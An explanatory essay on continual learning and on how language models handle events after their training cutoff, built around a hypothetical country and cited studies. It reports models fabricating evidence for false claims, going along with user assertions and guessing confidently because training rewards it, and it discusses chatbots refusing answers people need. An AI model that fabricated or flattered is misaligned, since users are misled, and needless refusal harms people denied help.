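The opposite rankings follow from a general trade-off between adapting quickly and filtering out noise, which CLAM's gate formula can illustrate. Suppose a system keeps an estimate and replaces a share g of it with each new report. After n reports, a fraction (1 − g)ⁿ of the old estimate remains, so a larger g replaces it faster. If the reports contain independent noise, the variance of the estimate settles at g/(2 − g) of the variance of a single report, so a larger g also leaves more noise.

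| Share replaced, g | Reports needed to remove about 90% of the old value | Share of the noise variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 5% |

The first rule suits a change of prime minister, because one reliable report is enough to establish it and waiting for 22 would take far too long, while the second suits the changing politics of Velland's mining towns. A system that used a single rule for both would either keep believing that Orr was prime minister for too long or abandon a sound political pattern after one unexpected result.

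One natural solution is to let the system set g for each item, as CLAM does. Hope also learns how fast its fast memory should learn and forget. The benefit so far is small. With only the weight change available, CLAM's learned gate scored 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points higher on LoCoMo than a version that always overwrote the old state. A system could also use prior information about the type of fact, since offices change hands on a particular day and voting habits usually don't. That would work less well for a case like the Quorates, because it may be unclear for months whether they are a passing protest or a lasting change in how people vote.

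### The dispute over whether models need this

The podcaster Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". His essay on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) argues that large companies have not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because managers are slow to adapt. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, and that Patel did not expect a solution within the next few years. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that if a humanlike learner were close, companies would have little reason to train so many separate skills into models beforehand. That inference is fairly weak, since a company might train in skills simply because customers will pay for them now.

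Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is associated with a different version of the argument. In 2024, he and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on "loss of plasticity", in which a network becomes worse at learning new things as it keeps training. A system could therefore remember everything it had learned and still struggle to learn about new developments. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in a model with 8 billion weights that learned six sets of facts in turn. It kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned about each earlier set, but its score on a newly learned set fell from 0.761 for the first to 0.376 for the last. Their method limits how much each weight can change, which probably accounts for part of the decline.

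Transformer, however, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Others think continual learning in the weights may be unnecessary, because long contexts, saved notes, web search and frequent retraining can serve the same purpose.

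By December 2026, events had partly supported both sides. Models became much more capable while their weights normally stayed fixed between releases, so the lack of continual learning has held back general progress less than Patel's argument suggested. New models also arrive with training data only a few months old, and their contexts hold about a million tokens. Cortex and CLAM show real progress on continual learning, but Cortex's better version still failed about half of the questions that required a further inference, and CLAM was tested only up to 7 billion weights, so Douglas's prediction looks premature.

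A note or a search is enough for a system to learn about a new prime minister, but probably not for it to recognise a social or political pattern that nobody has yet described. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge in the weights might help with such patterns, because a search can miss an item whose relevance becomes clear only halfway through the reasoning. They leave the question open, since a system can also search several times.

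### What constant updating could break

None of these designs checks whether the information is true. In Cortex, the model writes the practice answers with the new text in its prompt. In the FutureBench experiments, most models given new text this way adopted false answers about recent events at least as readily as true ones. An automatic procedure would then train those answers into the weights. If a system learned 500 news items a month and 2% were false, it would absorb 120 falsehoods in a year, with no source attached to them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing and validating what to learn remains a separate problem.

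An update can succeed at its task but damage the model's other abilities, and a developer who tests only the task will miss the damage. In one test, a 20-billion-weight model learned from its experience in a text game about household chores. The low-rank version of Cortex recovered the full benefit of that experience, with a consolidation rate of 101%, but the model kept only 23% of its performance on general tests. With the structural version, the model did almost as well at the game and kept 95% of its general performance.

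Updating a deployed model raises a further problem because safety tests apply only to the weights that were tested. Liu and colleagues argue that this is the main drawback of updating, since a model's benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact file. Their method works with models that store each weight as one of 16 values. If the nearest stored values are 0.1 and 0.2, a weight at 0.1 can move to 0.14 and still round back to 0.1. The method keeps all updates within these gaps, so they can remove an update completely and recover the original file.

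This makes updates reversible, but not necessarily safe. Liu and colleagues state that the updated model behaves differently, so the earlier tests do not cover it. After six updates, their 8-billion-weight model scored 13.7 percentage points lower on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also warns that much technical AI safety research assumes fixed weights. A design like CLAM would make testing harder still, because every user could end up with a slightly different model.

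Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose testing every update against a fixed set of requests and measuring

D = share of requests for which the new version chooses a different type of response

The types of response might be answering, declining, passing the request to a person or approving an action. If an update changes the type of response for 30 out of 1,000 requests, D is 0.03, and somebody should inspect those 30. D cannot detect a change in the content of an answer. A model that confidently named Orr before an update and a hoaxer's candidate afterwards would have a D of zero, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well.

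### Notes first, weights later

Abbas and colleagues conclude that a system should first store new information outside the weights, observe how it is used, and then train the weights only on what proves stable. A layer of rules between the two stores would record where each item came from, who may retrieve it and when it expires. *RADE* reports no experiment testing this design, but several of the results above support it. A wrong note is easy to delete, and excerpts alone performed better than the weight change alone in all three of CLAM's models.

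In Velland, the system would save a dated note as soon as reliable sources reported Marr's appointment. The note would give Orr's last day in office, because Ahmed and colleagues found that some models could not tell whether a document still applied unless the prompt stated its end date. If Marr was still in office at the next scheduled update, the training data could include her appointment and its consequences. Paul Dent's few days as acting prime minister would never go into the training data. An early note on the Quorates could keep all the conflicting descriptions, with their sources, until it was clear which were accurate.

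The approach has drawbacks. A store of notes can contain outdated or planted material, and Abbas and colleagues cite attacks that extracted private information from such stores. The system may also fail to find the right note, as CLAM's did for about a third of the questions. A fact that has been stable for a year can change the next day, so the notes must be able to override the weights even after an item has moved into the weights. In *New News*, however, training on an item sometimes made models worse at using the same item in their prompt.

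Waiting for stability is hardest to apply to gradual change, because the individual reports never settle into a single new fact. For the mining towns, the system would do better to keep every dated election result and recalculate the pattern as each one arrives. It could then be trained on the new pattern once enough elections supported it, and go back to the stored results if the pattern changed again.

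## Whether models should admit ignorance about recent change

Until models can reliably learn after release, a chatbot's weights will be months or years out of date. Developers can't remove that ignorance, but they can influence how the chatbot handles it.

### The argument

The case for admitting ignorance has three premises:

1. A model's weights contain nothing, or almost nothing, about events after its training cutoff.
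2. Some of the facts in the weights change.
3. A model that has today's date can estimate how much time has passed and which facts may have changed.

The conclusion is that a model should tell people what may have changed instead of denying it.

Probability theory supports the view that a model should not deny an event after its training cutoff just because it has no record of it. Suppose a user asks about a coup that may have taken place after the cutoff. The weights would contain no record of the coup whether or not it happened, so the missing record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. When ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Maduro, it treated a missing record as evidence. For events well before the cutoff, a missing record does count against a report, because newspapers would have covered a real coup. The last months before the cutoff fall in between, since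 the training text covers them thinly.

A model does not have to stay neutral on every claim about events after its training data ends. General knowledge is enough to reject a report that a summit's organisers implanted microchips in their guests, whenever the summit took place.

### Refusing, dating the answer and searching

A model can admit ignorance by refusing to answer, by answering with a date attached, or by searching. *Asking For An Old Friend* describes a case in which the choice matters. In February 2025 a German landlord gives a tenant notice, and the tenant objects by email. The law used to require a signed letter but has accepted email since 1 January 2025. A model that answered from the old law alone would wrongly tell the tenant that his objection was invalid.

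If the model refuses to answer, it avoids the mistake, but the tenant learns nothing. From a dated answer, he would learn that the objection needed a signed letter under the law as it stood in 2024, and that he should check the current wording of section 574b of the Civil Code. That answer would be true whatever parliament did later. A search could settle the question if it returned the right version of the law. In the paper's tests, web search improved results inconsistently, but models did much better when the researchers supplied only the versions in force on the relevant date.

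Searching is usually the best choice when a model can do it. Otherwise, the model can answer and state the date of its information. Refusing makes sense mainly when people are likely to act on old information despite the date, as they might with the dose of a medicine.

### A simple rule for staleness

To choose between these responses, a model needs some idea of how likely a fact is to have changed. If a fact is equally likely to change in any month, the chance that it still holds is

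P(still holds) = exp(−t/T)

Here t is the number of years since the cutoff and T is the average number of years that facts of this kind last. For an office-holder with T = 4 and t = 1.5, the chance that they are still in office is about 0.69. The 2% monthly chance in the earlier coup example also corresponds to a T of about four years. The values of T in this table are illustrative.

| Fact | T | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
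|---|---|---|---|---|
| A football club's head coach | 1.5 years | 72% | 37% | 14% |
| An office-holder | 4 years | 88% | 69% | 47% |
| A section of a statute | 20 years | 98% | 93% | 86% |
| A capital city | 500 years | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Small risks add up when an answer depends on many facts. If legal advice rests on ten sections of law, each with a 93% chance of still holding, and the sections change independently, the advice has about a 48% chance of being fully up to date.

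The right response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If giving an outdated answer is 100 times as bad as having to search, and the search is reliable, the model should search whenever the chance of a change exceeds 1%. For a section of law with T = 20, the chance passes 1% within three months.

The rule fails when changes follow a calendar. Suppose Velland has to hold an election six months after the cutoff, and sitting prime ministers win 60% of the time. The chance that Tomas Orr is still in office is close to 1 on the day before the vote and about 0.6 soon afterwards, but the rule gives 0.88 both times. A model should use the election date, which it may well have learned in training. It also has to measure t from the date its reliable knowledge ends. If that is six months before its training data ends, t is 2 instead of 1.5, and the chance that the office-holder is still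 in office falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

A change of a kind that has never happened is a harder problem. If Velland has been a monarchy for 300 years, nobody can calculate how long its monarchies last, because none has ended. Even a pessimistic T of 100 years gives a 98.5% chance that the monarchy still exists after 18 months, so a model that followed the rule would rarely mention that it might have ended. The rule gives no answer for the Quorates, because the model's weights contain no fact about them that could go out of date.

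### How often models admit it

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2. The researchers then used a statistical method to find the dates when a model's average score dropped sharply.

| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Drops in the scores | Refusals after the last drop |
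|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

All five models gave a cutoff earlier than the one their developers stated, in one case by almost three years. This matters for the third premise because a model that is wrong about its cutoff will also be wrong about how much time has passed.

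Many models had two drops, which Pęzik and colleagues call partial cutoffs. They suggest these may correspond to separate training stages. But at least eleven models from nine developers had a drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training stage in the same week, so the cause may be a shared source of web text or a change in the difficulty of the questions.

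Refusal rates after the last drop ranged from 13% to 99%. Models that refused less often usually gave wrong answers instead. Assuming refusals scored zero, GPT-OSS-120B's attempted answers after its cutoff averaged about 0.3 out of 2. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47% of the questions between its two drops, but its attempted answers averaged about 1.75. The prompt invited models to admit ignorance, so they probably admit it less often in ordinary conversation.

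*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 20,000 true and false claims from Chinese fact-checking sites. Given the false claim that a butcher in Jilin province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, one model replied that this was no rumour and invented a police report and a local government statement to support it. On average, models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time, although one, Yi-large, did so more than 95% of the time. The average is hard to interpret because the paper attributes it to tests on claims that the models could have seen in training, where they had less reason to mention a cutoff. More tellingly, 75% of explanations in samples of time-sensitive claims contradicted the facts. Rewording claims as questions reduced invention and led GPT-4o to acknowledge gaps in its knowledge more often, which suggests that models partly go along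 with what users assert.

As the tests on former office-holders showed, models can give old answers even after they have learned the new ones. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on changes they had already learned. When the prompt contained no date, 12 models gave only the old answer 89% to 100% of the time. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so 6% to 70% of the time, and 0% to 38% when the system prompt contained a date after the reform. An outdated answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the new fact, and a model that apologised for its cutoff in such a case would be giving the wrong reason.

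The subject of a claim also affects whether a model admits ignorance. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a model on 800 false claims about eight events that it reported not knowing. For claims about the Paris Olympics, the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore and two other events, the model reported having no basis for a verdict 55% to 63% of the time. For claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, it did so only 17% of the time. Conspiracy theories about the Forum are much older than the model's cutoff, so it could often recognise the pattern. It would be just as likely to recognise the pattern in a true report that resembled an old conspiracy theory.

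### Whether a model can detect stale facts

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Forgetting* that models were no less confident about facts that had changed. They tested six models on heads of government, football coaches, company chairs and owners. Existing methods based on a model's uncertainty or on internal signs of error scored between 0.49 and 0.57 at picking out the changed facts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

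The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activity, using facts labelled as changed or unchanged. It scored between 0.83 and 0.95. When two models received the same question about a fact that had changed between their cutoff dates, the probe nearly always gave the older model a higher score.

The weights can't contain a record of a change that happened after training, so the probe must be detecting something else. It may detect signs that a change was likely, such as the type of post, since coaches lose their jobs more often than owners sell their companies. It may also detect that the year in the question is later than the model's training text. If so, the models already contain some of the information needed to apply the staleness rule, but their answers don't reflect it. Elbadry and colleagues report that using the probe to decide when to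 search gave comparable accuracy with fewer searches. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

### Why training discourages admission

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead of admitting ignorance because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", so developers who optimise for these tests train models to guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Web search does not remove this incentive, because guessing still improves the average score when the search finds nothing conclusive.

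They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, which is separate from the t in the staleness rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right then expects

score = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. In the office-holder example, c is 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the expected score is 0.38. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the expected score is −0.24, so the model should admit that it doesn't know.

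This is a clear improvement, but it still has no category for an answer that states the date it applies to. "Orr was prime minister at the end of 2024" is true and useful, yet a grader who expects "Marr" would probably mark it wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every response, and that models can also signal uncertainty by hedging or asking questions.

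People's preferences add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. When developers train a model on those ratings, it learns to sound certain.

Some researchers have changed the reward used in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence p along with its answer, and combines a reward for correctness with a penalty based on the Brier score:

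reward = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging a threshold-based reward over all thresholds. For an answer with a 69% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.48 if the model states 69% and 0.38 if it claims certainty. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn nothing, so the model does better by giving its best answer and stating its actual confidence.

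However, such training may not help with recent change. If every practice question is marked against the answer that was correct when the training text was written, a model that names Orr with full confidence will get full marks. To learn to doubt such answers, it would need practice questions whose answers changed after that text was written.

Zheng and colleagues used a more direct method, training a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Their tests are set in a simulated future with a cutoff of December 2035. Half the questions concern invented events from before the cutoff, and the better reply is that the model has no record of them. The rest concern later events, and the better reply is that they fall after the cutoff. The worse reply is always an invented answer stated with full confidence. This teaches a model to distinguish two kinds of ignorance, but every question names its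 event, and the date determines the right reply, whereas a question like "Who governs Velland?" names no event and gives no date.

### What developers tell their models

Developers can also address the problem in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024), an early example, gives the current date and instructs the model to answer "the way a highly informed individual in August 2023 would" if talking to someone from the current date. This is a good model of the right attitude, because someone who had gone 18 months without news would not insist that nothing had happened.

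Later instructions became more specific. According to PromptLayer's *what we can learn from anthropics system prompt updates*, Anthropic told one model in late 2024 never to describe events as unverified or rumours, and later replaced an instruction to mention the cutoff with one to search automatically for current news.

In the November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. It instructs the model to answer questions about current office-holders with its latest information, note that this may be outdated and point to web search. The model should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check, and should mention the cutoff only when relevant. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds that the model should admit it doesn't know a name or figure when it has no real basis for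 one. These instructions closely match the argument's conclusion, and a chatbot that followed them would not have denied Maduro's capture.

General instructions have not always been enough, and Anthropic has also had to supply particular facts. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president. Without that sentence, the model would deny that he was, because it had an early training cutoff and knew that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff. In the prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic similarly describes a suspension of two of its models in June 2026 and tells the model not to deny it. Such notices work only for changes that the company has thought to include.

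OpenAI's guidelines also ask its models to express uncertainty by default, though other instructions can override this, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. But a mistake in the prompt can make a model too cautious about recent facts. In the OpenAI forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, developers reported that the company's built-in prompt gave GPT-5.4 the wrong knowledge cutoff. The model then would not reliably state later facts, although one user had obtained news up to June 2025 from it without web search.

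The published prompts are incomplete evidence. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that they apply to some chats with web search turned off, and that the company does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on. The published prompts also show only what a company asks its model to do, which may differ from what the model does.

### Caveats on everything

One objection is that models will attach warnings to every answer and people will stop reading the warnings. A warning that appears whether or not a fact has changed doesn't help people judge whether it has. The staleness rule partly solves this, because a model could warn people about office-holders but not about capital cities.

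This works only if the model recognises that an answer depends on something that can change. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed medical attention. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, though the question doesn't look like one about current events. The model relied on older, less protective American standards and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

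A vague warning also does little to correct a false answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a chatbot as spreading misinformation if it repeats a false claim with only a note of caution. A useful caveat has to specify what may have changed and when the information dates from.

### What refusals withhold

A second objection is that cautious models withhold news that people need. NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's results for August 2024 and August 2025. The share of correct rebuttals here is 100% minus the other two figures.

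| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Rebutted the false claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard emphasises that chatbots repeated false claims almost twice as often once they stopped declining to answer. But the chatbots also rebutted more false claims, so the refusals had prevented correct answers as well as false ones. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that chatbots gained web access over the same period, so the end of refusals can't explain the whole change. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that a slightly different group of chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

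These rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that some of its prompts deliberately imitate people who want to confirm a belief or spread propaganda. Every question also concerns a false claim, as in NPR's test, so the audits can't measure how much true news models withhold when they refuse to answer, for example when someone asks whether a coup has happened in their city.

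People who get no answer may also turn to a worse source, since search engines did worse than chatbots in NPR's test.

A model can avoid repeating falsehoods without refusing to answer. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 neither Claude nor Perplexity declined to answer, yet Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Perplexity nearly 47%. Judging sources better therefore seems to matter more than refusing more often.

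Admitting ignorance can still be the best response in the first hours of an event. NewsGuard (2025) found that reliable information was often scarce at that stage, while false claims spread quickly. Its "fail rate" nevertheless counted both non-responses and false claims as failures. A chatbot that reported conflicting early accounts, with their sources and times, would be more useful than one that refused to answer or picked a side.

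### Changes a model cannot name

The hardest objection is that a model can't flag a change it has no concept of. The staleness rule can lead it to warn that Orr may no longer be prime minister, but nothing in its weights would lead it to mention the Quorates. It could add that other things may have changed in ways it can't name. This caveat is true but, like a catch-all hypothesis, it makes no predictions and doesn't tell the user what to check.

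The objection shows that admitting ignorance can't replace noticing new developments. But it doesn't justify denying that a movement exists, because a model can avoid that mistake even if it never imagined the movement. If a user mentions the Quorates, the model can reply that it has no record of the name, that the movement may be newer than its training text, and that a search would help.

Putting dates in an answer also works for changes a model can't anticipate. A model can write "In every election from 1974 to 2024, the side that carried the mining towns won the country" without guessing what might break the pattern, and the sentence remains true even though "The side that carries the mining towns wins the country" became false after 2024. A reader who knows there has been an election since can see what to check.
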